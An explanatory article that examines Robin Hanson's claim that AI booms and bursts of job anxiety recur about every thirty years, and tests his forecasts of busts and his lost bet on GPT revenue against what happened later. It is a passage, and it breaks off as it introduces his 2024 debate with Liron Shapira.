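# Robin Hanson on recurring AI hype cycles and the large language model boom

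## The claim that AI excitement comes in waves

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University, known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. For more than a decade he has argued that excitement and alarm about intelligent machines surge roughly every thirty years. He says each surge brings predictions that machines will soon take all the jobs, and that these predictions turn out wrong every time. He concludes that people should judge the present surge, around ChatGPT and its successors, largely by how the earlier ones turned out. Forecasters call this the outside view, which means estimating how a case will go from the record of similar cases rather than from its own details.

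Hanson once believed the forecasts himself. In 1982 or 1983, when the press was promising that AI would soon transform the economy, he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago. In the physics library he came across articles by Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who built programs to make discoveries. Hanson told the story on a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), released on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He described his younger self as "naive even, and impressionable". In 1984 he took two master's degrees and left for Silicon Valley to pursue both AI and hypertext publishing, the forerunner of the World Wide Web. His faculty page, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA and a doctorate in social science from the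 California Institute of Technology.

He has put the claim in several ways, and his lists of waves don't quite match. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, wrote that "many have cried this wolf before" and mentioned the 1960s and 1980s. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he named booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, as well as the one then under way. The 2022 podcast has the longest list: the 1820s, 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s to 90s, and 2010s. In March 2023, in "AI Risk, Again" on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote of bursts of anxiety "roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s".

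These lists include both AI booms and bursts of concern. An AI boom is a period of fast-rising investment, hiring and press attention. A burst of concern, Hanson's phrase, is a period of public worry that machines will soon take all jobs or escape control, and it can happen without any AI investment. A bust, or AI winter, is the fall in funding and interest after a boom.

### What happened in each wave

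The first wave came during the Industrial Revolution. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in the 1810s, and in 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that machines could harm workers. According to the Los Angeles Times book review *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* (2015), later economists treated the Luddites as a joke because industry made the world far richer and created more jobs than it destroyed.

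The 1910s are the weakest entry on Hanson's list. He named no machine, book or panic from that decade, and he left it out when he repeated the list a moment later.

The 1930s are better documented but messier than Hanson's summary suggests. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes John Maynard Keynes writing on technology and unemployment in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". It also covers the economist Alvin Hansen, whose 1938 book *Full Recovery or Stagnation?* expressed the fear that innovation had run out, which is close to the opposite of fearing that machines will do everything. Nobody was investing in AI, since there were no electronic computers to run it on. The investment boom Hanson connects with the period was a general boom in technology stocks, which ended in the crash of 1929.

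In the 1960s, worry about jobs coincided with funding for AI for the first time. Thomas Haigh's history *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that more than half of the world's AI funding reportedly came from one arm of the US military, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and that most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organizations. The public debate about automation stopped abruptly in the mid-1960s, when the United States had only about 16,000 computers, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020).

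Sources disagree about whether a bust followed. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the usual account, with a first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. But Haigh found that membership in the main American special interest group on AI nearly tripled during the 1970s, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories may have suffered while the field grew around them. This weakens the case for a regular cycle of boom and bust, though it doesn't make Simon's forecast any more accurate.

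The 1980s fit Hanson's pattern best. The technology was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds of if-then rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation boasted that its system for configuring computer orders and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. But the rules were expensive to maintain. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Few companies could afford that. In what Haigh calls a two-decade slump, mentions of AI in print fell to less than a third of their peak by 2010.

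That slump makes it harder to count the 1990s as an AI boom, as Hanson does. In 2019 he listed a boom in that decade, and in 2022 he pointed to the dot-com boom and to IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997. Most of the money in the technology boom of those years went into the internet, and AI as a field was in the middle of its winter.

The 2010s wave came from deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. These are webs of simple units, and a computer adjusts the strength of the connections between them by working through examples. Google, Facebook and Microsoft put billions of dollars into deep learning, and the frenzy soon outgrew that of the 1980s, Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM. The wave also brought worry about jobs. Hanson's 2015 article reviewed one such warning, Martin Ford's *Rise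 of the Robots*, and in 2016 he forecast a bust in an essay that TechSpot republished as *This AI boom will also bust*.

### How regular the waves are

Taking the middle of each period as its date gives these intervals.

| Wave | Date used | Years since the last | AI investment boom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820s | 1825 | – | No, worry about factory machines |
| 1910s | 1915 | 90 | No |
| 1930s | 1935 | 20 | No, worry during the Depression |
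| 1960s | 1965 | 30 | Yes, mostly government money |
| 1980s–90s | 1990 | 25 | Yes in the 1980s; internet shares in the 1990s |
| 2010s | 2015 | 25 | Yes, mostly company money |

From the 1930s on, the average gap is about 27 years, so "roughly every three decades" is a fair description, but the pattern is weak evidence of a regular cycle. There are only three gaps, and the dates are accurate only to within a decade. Moving one wave by five years (to 1985, the height of expert systems) changes two of the gaps from 25 years each to 20 and 30. The Los Angeles Times review offers a simpler explanation, that such alarms appear whenever the economy turns down or machines improve suddenly, neither of which happens at regular intervals.

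Events since the podcast don't fit a thirty-year cycle well, because either the 2010s wave never ended or another came two decades early. Hanson placed November 2022 toward the tail end of the 2010s boom, or at least past its peak. Excitement then surged around large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Senator counted papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title at a leading AI conference and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He also cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024.

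Hanson's argument would lose little if he dropped the claim that the waves come at regular intervals, though. It depends on the earlier forecasts having failed, whatever the timing. He has good support for those failures, since Mokyr and colleagues also write of "largely failed predictions" of calamity.

### From five failures to "no more than one in five"

The inference starts from the problem of whom to believe. On many subjects, Hanson told the Future of Life Institute podcast, a few passionate advocates face a large, bored majority. His example was the people who believe in a conspiracy behind the September 11 attacks. In any debate the advocates look better informed, because the subject is the centre of their lives and the sceptics spend little time on it, so an outsider learns little from who wins the argument.

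But if the same kind of advocate has repeatedly predicted that the same thing would happen soon, an outsider can check the record. If the prediction has been made five times and failed each time, Hanson said, the chance this time is "maybe no more than one in five". He added that one in five could still be big enough to deserve attention. For a fast AI transition in particular, he would say only that the chance was above one in a thousand, and he wasn't sure how far above.

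A standard formula for this kind of problem is the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It applies when a forecaster knows only the record and initially considers every possible success rate equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in five trials, that chance is 1/7, or about 14 percent, slightly below Hanson's ceiling.

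The answer depends on what counts as a trial. Leaving out the doubtful 1910s gives 1/6. Starting in the 1930s, as Hanson did in 2023, leaves three failures and gives 1/5, which is his number. Counting only the earlier AI investment booms, in the 1960s and 1980s, gives 1/4. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain however they are counted. A process that succeeded 45 percent of the time would still produce five straight failures about once in twenty tries. The record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain that this wave will succeed, but it doesn't justify near certainty that it will fail.

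Laplace's rule also assumes that every wave has the same chance of success, which is hard to believe of a technology that builds on its earlier progress. The best computers of the mid-1960s could not come close to a modern $600 laptop, as The American Interest points out, and in the 1930s there were none. Hanson's answer, in a blog post quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate*, is that jobs differ by many orders of magnitude in how good a machine must be to take them over. If jobs are spread fairly evenly over that range, exponential progress in machines displaces workers only slowly and steadily, which is what he thinks the past shows. But the argument fails if many jobs are clustered at one level of difficulty, and the five past waves provide no evidence about levels that machines had not yet reached.

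A deeper objection is that any technology that finally succeeds does so after a run of failures. The record just before a success looks the same as the record just before another failure, so nobody can tell from the count alone which will come next. Hanson accepts that some wave will be the last, since he expects machines to take most jobs eventually, and he worries that repeated false alarms will lead people to ignore the true one. In 2015 he guessed that human-level AI, meaning machines able to do nearly everything human workers do, was at least two to four centuries away. At one wave every thirty years, that makes about seven to thirteen more, and if each is equally likely to be the last, this one's chance is between 1/7 and 1/13. That range is sensible, but it depends on his estimate of how far away human-level AI is, and someone who thinks it is twenty years away can look at the same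 five failures and expect success.

It also matters which failures a forecaster counts. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that overoptimistic early predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer were eventually met and surpassed. Senator lists three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, a slow deflation to realistic use, and what he calls explosion, where the technology transforms the world, as the internet did after the hype of the late 1990s. Hanson counts that same hype among the false alarms. He is right about the forecast that all jobs would vanish, but anyone who judged the internet by the dot-com crash made a bad mistake. Hanson's own move to California had a similarly mixed result, since only one of the two futures he went there to join in 1984, the Web, arrived about ten years later.

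Critics have pressed this point about the choice of comparison. In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that everything depends on which trends one extrapolates, and that the real disagreement is over how special AI is among technologies. The odds of this alarm being right become tiny if the comparison includes every technology that ever frightened anyone, but there are hardly any earlier cases to count if it includes only machines that can already write and program.

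Hanson replies that everybody says this. When the podcast's host, Gus Docker, suggested that earlier forecasters might have had worse data or thought less clearly, Hanson answered that contrarians as a group are usually wrong, and that each set of them knows this and explains why its own case is different. The columnist David Brooks had claimed that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data had changed things. In the post that Afflictor quotes, Hanson responded that the same was true in most of the earlier booms. In the AI Impacts interview, he also proposed tracking how often insiders think they see radical potential and how often they are right.

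This is a good reply to anyone who cites a feature that every boom has had, but it has less force against a measured difference from earlier booms, as Hanson acknowledges. He said on the podcast that contrarians vary, and that the evidence for UFOs, though he doubts they are alien craft, is better than the evidence for ghosts and fairies. Someone still has to look at the particulars, and for AI he would ask, "do we see it now different than we saw it then?"

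## 2012 to 2019: why he expected the deep learning boom to bust

Besides the record of earlier waves, Hanson had his own estimate of how far away human-level AI was, which he made in August 2012, just before deep learning took off. That summer, almost twenty years after leaving AI research, he presented a paper at a conference of probability specialists. The demonstration that most impressed him there was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27 percent of its sentences true, and only 8 percent of the sentences picked out an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is".

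He guessed that in twenty years the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best, and that progress hadn't noticeably sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If other areas were similar, he wrote, there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

### Distance divided by pace

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, which leaves 20/*f* − 20 years to go. At 5 percent that is 400 − 20 = 380 years, and at 10 percent it is 200 − 20 = 180. The two to four centuries he gave in 2015 match the totals before the first 20 years are subtracted.

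Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects their answers. The table shows most of them, along with the years remaining, calculated from the formula.

| Field | Who answered | Covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Speeding up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | No |
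| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 | No |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | No answer |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | No answer |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Yes |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 380 | Slowing down |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | 380 | Yes |
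| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Yes |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Yes |

The method is attractive because it asks experts about something they have watched happen. Hanson distrusted direct forecasts. In the September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he granted that researchers asked for a date usually say 40 or 50 years. But when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the times given were about twice as long. He argued that if machines can do everything more cheaply, they will, so the two dates should be close.

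Still, nobody has a unit for measuring the distance. Peter Norvig of Google told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years, and AI Impacts could not turn that into a percentage. Small errors also change the forecast greatly when the percentages are this low. An expert who says 5 percent when the true figure is 10 adds 200 years to the forecast.

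By 2016, Hanson's own sample included evidence against the assumption of a steady pace. Four people had reported acceleration, and three of them (Kelley, Kautz and Legault) placed it in the previous two to five years, when deep learning was spreading. Acceleration can shorten the forecast considerably. If a field covered 5 percent of the distance to human level in the last twenty years while its pace doubled every ten, and the doubling continues, it will get there in about 39 more years, instead of the 380 implied by a steady pace.

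A larger survey supports the same conclusion. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts that the researcher Katja Grace surveyed leading AI scientists in 2016 and received 352 replies. Some answered a version of Hanson's question about their own field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI) applied his calculation to 107 of these answers and got a median of 36 years, counting from 2020. The same calculation on Hanson's sample gave 372 years. In the larger survey, 67 percent said progress was accelerating, compared with 44 percent of those who answered that question for Hanson.

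Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, which explains part of the gap. When AI Impacts counted only respondents with that much experience, the median rose to 142 years, though only eight respondents were left. The answers from those with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Alternatively, most of the progress may have been recent, in which case the veterans were averaging a fast decade with a slow one, and the newcomers had a better idea of the current pace.

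For language, the second explanation looks right. ChatGPT appeared nine years after Cardie's answer put human-level language 80 years away, and six years after Kautz's answer put it 180 years away. The explanation may not hold for robotic grasping.

Hanson's calculation also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may instead expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills. Hanson had asked about each field as people conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out areas that happened to do well. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the survey could hardly detect a new method that cut across the old fields.

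### Big pipes and small pipes

In December 2016 Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias about what deep learning could do for the economy in the near term. He compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an invention would make for dramatic demonstrations and get into the news. But if most of the value of pipes is in small ones, it would be worth much less than an invention that made every kind of pipe cheaper, which might be worth as much as everything people now spend on pipes.

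Hanson built the case on his most popular tweet, which relayed a computer scientist's remark that most firms wanting advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is a basic statistical method that fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to past cases. Hanson wrote that almost everyone who had seen such projects from the inside agreed.

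He argued that firms get most of their value from prediction by applying simple methods to small sets of data. The obstacle is usually something other than the method, such as data in poor shape, a department that doesn't want to give up control of its data, or the need to reorganize the firm to act on better predictions. Deep learning does little to remove these obstacles, works best with plentiful data, and needs expensive specialists. But it was fashionable, so managers who didn't understand it pressed their staff to use it, and the staff at least appeared to comply. Hanson thought the resulting waste might outweigh the gains from the few big successes, though he left the net result open.

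Hanson was arguing against the idea that deep learning was the start of something that would take over the economy. The best-known estimate came from the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2013 put about 47 percent of US employment at risk of computerization, "perhaps over the next decade or two". *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) describes their method. At a workshop with machine learning experts, they used job descriptions to label 70 of 702 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended those labels to the rest. Frey and Osborne admitted that the labels were subjective. Treating each job as a single unit also raises the estimate. *Revisiting the risk of automation* (2017) found that the share of US jobs at risk drops from 38 percent to 9 percent when the calculation allows for the variety of tasks within each occupation.

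Hanson made a different objection. A technology about to do half of all work would be creating value equal to a large fraction of the world economy, and the firms selling it would soon be taking in a similar fraction of world income. He argued that people should therefore already be seeing an astonishing success rate and big new revenues in many industries. Instead he heard that, in the areas where most of the value lay, most attempts produced less than the old methods would have. He later added that share prices should have risen far more than they had.

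The test is good, but Hanson's evidence is weak because he relied on what he had "heard" and gave no figures. People inside ordinary firms could judge what deep learning was doing for them in 2016 much better than they could predict what it would do once it became cheaper and easier to use.

He allowed for exceptions and thought self-driving cars were a plausible one. But he wrote that even if they displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the historical range for job automation. To be clearly outside that range, automation would have to eliminate another ten jobs as big as driving in the same period, and even that would fall short of eliminating half of all jobs in two decades.

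The essay's title is bolder than its closing forecast. Hanson wrote that, to the extent the boom rested on hopes of remaking the economy, "this boom must soon bust". He didn't say how much of the boom rested on such hopes, what would count as a bust, or how long "soon" meant. The closest he came to a deadline was saying that the technology couldn't remake the world economy in two decades, a period that ends in December 2036. But "soon" was wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, since companies were still investing heavily in AI eight years later.

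The pipe analogy has also become less accurate in one respect. It fits a technology that each firm has to train on its own data with its own specialists. A firm can now rent a language model that someone else has trained and use it for small jobs, so the new invention does fit small pipes. Its value in those jobs is a question of revenue, which Hanson later bet on.

### Twenty years of job reports

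Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he wanted someone to track the automation of US jobs as a stand-in for AI progress. That December he published such a study with Keller Scholl, a graduate student at the Pardee RAND school. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used O\*NET, a public database that describes American occupations in detail. They measured automation by experts' reports of how automated each job was. They compared 1,505 of these reports, covering 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019, with pay, employment and 251 other features of the jobs.

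They also checked whether the features that mark a job as automated had changed, as they should if a new kind of machine were reaching new kinds of jobs. They found no such change. The 25 best features together explained about 55 percent of the differences in automation between jobs, and they were the same features throughout. The strongest was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which suggests older factory machinery more than neural networks. Pay, employment and two expert ratings of which jobs AI would threaten explained only about 15 percent, and they added little when combined with the 25 features.

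Hanson's *Automation* (2019), a blog post on the study, reports no significant change in the average level of automation either. Jobs had become more suitable for automation, enough to raise that level by about a third of a standard deviation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020), written when *Economics Letters* published a shortened version of the study, Hanson suggested that jobs had become more suitable because neighbouring tasks had already been automated. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or workers. Of the six effects that Scholl and Hanson tested, the only statistically significant one linked more automation to more employment.

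The study's main weakness is that the standards behind the reports may have changed over time. An expert in 2019 may call a job "moderately automated" when the same job would have looked highly automated in 1999. Scholl and Hanson acknowledged that, if standards had drifted, automation might have increased greatly without showing up in the reports. The finding about which jobs are automated is safer, since a general drift in standards would affect all jobs alike.

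The data are also thin, with fewer than two reports per job over two decades. This makes a change in any one job hard to measure, and noisy measurements of change tend to hide any effect on pay and employment. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) gives the employment result some independent support. It found only a weak relation, among US jobs from 2005 to 2015, between how automated a job was and how its employment later changed.

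The study is a useful check on the press coverage of the 2010s, because if a revolution had been well under way by 2019, some trace of it should have appeared in these reports. But Scholl and Hanson go further in the abstract and suggest that "workers have little to fear if such a revolution does come". That doesn't follow, because small changes in automation over twenty years in which they found no revolution are little evidence of what large and fast changes would do to wages. In May 2025, Hanson added a note that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had made little difference.

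### Small steps and early surprises

The AI Impacts interviewers also asked Hanson whether the 2012 estimate was still roughly his timeline. He still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and this boom looked to him like the earlier ones. Most of his answer was about the chance of an early surprise.

That chance depends on what he calls lumpiness, meaning how much of the progress comes in a few big jumps. If human-level AI arrives in a single jump that could come in any year, after an average wait of two centuries, the chance is half a percent every year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead takes many small steps, the wait might be 10 percent longer or shorter than two centuries, so the chance of its arriving next year is close to zero.

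He thought small steps far more likely. Most innovation consists of them, and he cited the fairly smooth improvement in the best locomotives since about 1800. Citations of research papers follow a similar pattern in every field, with a few heavily cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. The obvious counterexample in 2019 was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go. Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a large step, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He said researchers in the 1960s had thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything, and that people with long experience in AI could list the simplifications that had made Go easier than real problems.

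This argument is strong against a sudden leap from far behind, but much weaker against progress that speeds up smoothly. The field in the earlier example, whose pace doubles every ten years, makes no jumps and yet arrives centuries before the straight-line forecast. To rule that out, Hanson needed to show that the pace was steady, and the evidence for this was the part of his case that had been weakening since 2014.

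### A question about DeepMind's staff

A few months later, Hanson proposed a forecasting question: would the number of DeepMind employees fall by 20 percent over the next year? The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, had asked speakers at its late 2019 meeting for topics that the audience could forecast. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey reported Hanson's question as a prediction. Hanson replied in the comments that he had only offered a topic that could be settled in a year and that bore on the rest of his talk. He gave no probability. One reader put the chance of such a fall below 15 percent and offered to bet.

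McCluskey agreed with part of the larger argument. He thought many companies were looking into AI without much idea of what to do with it, and that this small bubble had probably peaked, along with the hype aimed at the general public. But he expected the strongest companies to suffer least in any bust, and DeepMind was owned by Alphabet, Google's rich parent company. He predicted DeepMind's growth would slow but not turn into a decline. For AI as a whole over about five years, he gave a 10 percent chance of a clear decline, a 40 percent chance of clearly no decline, and a 50 percent chance of an ambiguous result.

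He was right about DeepMind. eFinancialCareers (2019) reported that the company had about 700 staff in late 2017, after doubling in a year, and that LinkedIn showed 838 when its accounts for 2018 came out. A 20 percent cut from 838 would have left about 670. By December 2020 the company had around 1,000, according to Synced's *Alphabet Pledges to Keep Funding AI Subsidiary DeepMind* (2020). These counts come from different sources, and they can't be checked against the company's accounts for 2019 to 2024, which FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found give no average headcount. But no plausible error in the counts could turn that growth into a 20 percent fall.

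DeepMind's accounts do give spending on staff, which roughly doubled in 2017 and again in 2018, when it reached £398 million. It rose to £468 million in 2019, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020), and to only £473 million in 2020, according to Analytics India Magazine. So Hanson had picked a company whose growth was slowing. But DeepMind didn't shrink, and it grew much larger after 2020, partly because Google merged its Brain research team into it in 2023. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates that it had 4,013 employees in March 2026.

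## 2020 to 2024: large language models and the billion-dollar revenue bet

Hanson had a theory of machines that write fluent text before any good ones existed. In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, he treated knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. A writer picks each word to fit the ones before it, and the more earlier words a choice depends on, the higher the "order" of the correlation. Low-order correlations are easy for a machine because a program can count how often words occur together in a large collection of text.

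But counting soon stops working, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples, and most longer sequences never appear even in an enormous library. Statistical models can estimate some of the missing numbers, and Hanson had heard that machine learning could go a step further with about ten million examples per category. He thought much of what people know depends on "deep" structures of concepts, which don't reduce to low-order correlations.

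Hanson thought much of what people say is "babbling", his term for talk that gets by on low-order correlations between words. After eighteen years as a professor, he believed that the median student mostly learns which words sound right together, and usually fails exam questions whose right answer differs from the one that sounds right. He heard babbling in polite conversation and inspirational TED talks too. As machines slowly got better at babbling, he expected people to change how they talked so as not to sound like them. He also expected schools to have to work harder to stop students from using machines to write essays, which happened within six years.

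The theory has a gap that matters for everything he later said about LLMs. A machine that learns by predicting words isn't necessarily limited to low-order correlations. It is easier to predict the next line of a proof or a computer program after working out what the proof or program is doing, and a large enough network may learn to do that too. Hanson didn't estimate how much data or computing power this would take. His exam question is still a good test of whether a machine has learned to do it, and he could have predicted when one would pass.

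### The bet with Tabarrok

Hanson did attach a date to his forecast about revenue. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, an LLM that could write passable text on almost any subject. Hanson bet Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason, that products of this kind would earn less than $1 billion. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he gave the term as "the next 10 years, I guess", and he didn't mention the stakes. The written version, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models ...* on the forecasting site Metaculus, is stricter. It sets the deadline at the start of 2025 and counts customer revenue from the whole GPT line. The shorter term favoured Hanson because it gave the products less time to earn $1 billion.

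Hanson chose revenue because he wanted a measure close to what he cared about. Indirect measures can give earlier warning, he said on the podcast, but direct ones are clearer. If a new technology is about to change the economy, the most direct measure is whether customers will pay to use it. The test also doesn't rely on impressive demonstrations, which had accompanied earlier booms, or on agreement about what intelligence is.

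Forecasters gave him about even odds at the time, which he took as a sign that he wasn't "obviously wrong". He also argued that people who weren't sure GPT would earn even a billion dollars, roughly one part in 100,000 of the world economy, couldn't be talking about an economic revolution.

ChatGPT came out within a week of that podcast. *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, a prediction market question, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who cited reports that the company's revenue run rate was $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. These figures are current sales scaled up to a full year, not yearly totals, but they are enough to decide the bet.

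If sales grew at a constant percentage rate between those two dates, OpenAI took in about $0.7 billion in those six months. Even with no further growth, the total since August 2023 would have passed $1 billion in April 2024, and the last ten months of 2024 alone would have brought in almost $1.7 billion. Most of what OpenAI sold was access to GPT models. So Hanson lost, whether the billion means a running total or a single year's sales. By the time Metaculus closed the question, its 360 forecasters put his chance of winning at 0.1 percent.

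Losing one bet at even odds doesn't show much about a forecaster's judgment. The speed of the growth is more damaging to his argument. Hanson's marker for human-level AI is the point where computers and software earn as much as human labour, and workers worldwide earn something like $50 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue would have to grow 25,000-fold from its February 2024 level to match that. This would take about 25,000 years if it rose by $1 billion every six months, but only a little over seven if it doubled every six months, as it had just done. Nobody should expect a company to keep doubling for that long, but the gap between the two answers shows that a billion dollars being a small sum by comparison is little evidence of how far off human-level AI is. In 2022 a person could have been unsure whether GPT would earn a billion by 2025 and still have expected a revolution in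 the 2030s.

Hanson also planned to measure use through a 2026 Twitter poll asking programmers how many hours a week they spent with GPT-type coding tools. Metaculus' *How many hours a week will coders report using GPT-X Codex type tools* (2021) collected forecasts of the result from 49 people. When it closed in March 2023, their median was 4.2 hours, about a tenth of a working week, though the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.5 to 10.6 hours. A poll of one economist's followers is a rough measure, but it is a sensible addition to the revenue bet because people can use a tool heavily while paying very little for it.

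### Who was caught off guard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated Hanson in 2008 about foom, a sudden explosion in one AI system's power. In 2021 he complained that the sort of people who had accepted Hanson's arguments back then had been unprepared for AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, found this condescending. He said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him. He added that it's hard to tell who was surprised unless people state some predictions in advance.

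Hanson had stated one, and it turned out to be better evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint than the three programs Yudkowsky named. But Hanson knew what GPT-3 could do when he made the bet, so his mistake was about how many people would pay for its successors and how soon, an economist's question that he had chosen himself.

### One long boom or two

The surge after ChatGPT looks more like a continuation of the 2010s boom than a new wave ahead of schedule. GPT models use deep learning, many of the same companies funded both, and no bust came in between.

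On that reading, the thirty-year spacing still holds, but Hanson was wrong to think in 2022 that the boom had peaked. By the end of 2024 it had run for about twelve years and was still growing. If it lasts until around 2040, when the next wave is due, it will be hard to call it a wave.

Whether the 2010s and the large language model boom count as one boom or two hardly affects the outside-view odds of success. Counting the 2010s as a separate failure raises the number of past failures from five to six, which under Laplace's rule lowers the chance of success this time from 1/7 to 1/8. The choice matters more for interpreting the five earlier failures. Those booms had usually led to disappointing results within about a decade. If the current boom began in the 2010s, its sales were doubling ten years in.

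### What he thought chatbots lacked

ChatGPT also brought calls to slow or stop AI development from people who feared that such a system might have killed everyone. Hanson responded in "AI Risk, Again", published on Overcoming Bias in March 2023. He agreed that the chatbots were impressive, but said that demonstrations of unprecedented abilities had set off every earlier burst of concern too. The machine that people feared would have to improve itself, be able to do nearly anything, act on its own plans and hide its intentions. He wrote that the new chatbots were "especially unlike" that, so he thought it was an odd time to raise the alarm.

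Hanson was right about ChatGPT as it stood that month, because it replied to messages and did nothing in between. But the people he was answering were worried about where the method used to build it would lead.

In a short note added on 7 March, Hanson addressed the claim that models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) will match or beat humans if they get enough data and hardware. If some tokens stand for actions, that would cover many kinds of behaviour. Hanson didn't dispute this, but replied that it wouldn't be enough for a foom. He said that even to attempt one, a system would need to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI systems, and that even this might not be enough.

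That is a large concession from someone who expects this wave to end like the others. In 2017 Hanson thought word prediction led mostly to babbling. Now he left open that it might lead to human performance, which would end the run of failed forecasts even if no machine ever exploded in power. The note is a reasonable defence of his view that AI is unlikely to destroy the world soon, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far away.

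Hanson still relied on trends for his long-range forecast. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, growing a little under 5 percent a year. He wrote in the same post that, if past patterns hold, it will go through a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and then double every few months. Doubling every three months would make the economy sixteen times larger each year. He thought the most likely cause was AI, perhaps in the form of brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. So Hanson expects a bigger change from AI than most enthusiasts do, but much later.

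He returned to the subject in February 2024 in *Is AGI Far?*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They compared brain emulations with LLMs, and human brains with legacy software (old programs that an organization still depends on). They also discussed whether brains rot as software does, and why AI might be hard to maintain in the long run. Programmers say a large program rots when it gets harder to change as changes pile up. Rot is a serious problem for software that people patch for decades, but it's a weaker objection to LLMs, because a company can train a new one instead of patching the old one.

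The interview also covered why chess and routine benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, are poor predictors of what AI will do in the economy. The same distrust of demonstrations led Hanson to bet on revenue. It is the best part of his case, because a model can score well on a test and still be useless to an employer. But anyone who sets benchmarks aside for that reason has to take notice when customers start paying.

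### The argument with Shapira

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger of AI, debated Hanson for two hours in July 2024. Shapira put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 50 percent, and Hanson put it below 1 percent. Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what to measure.

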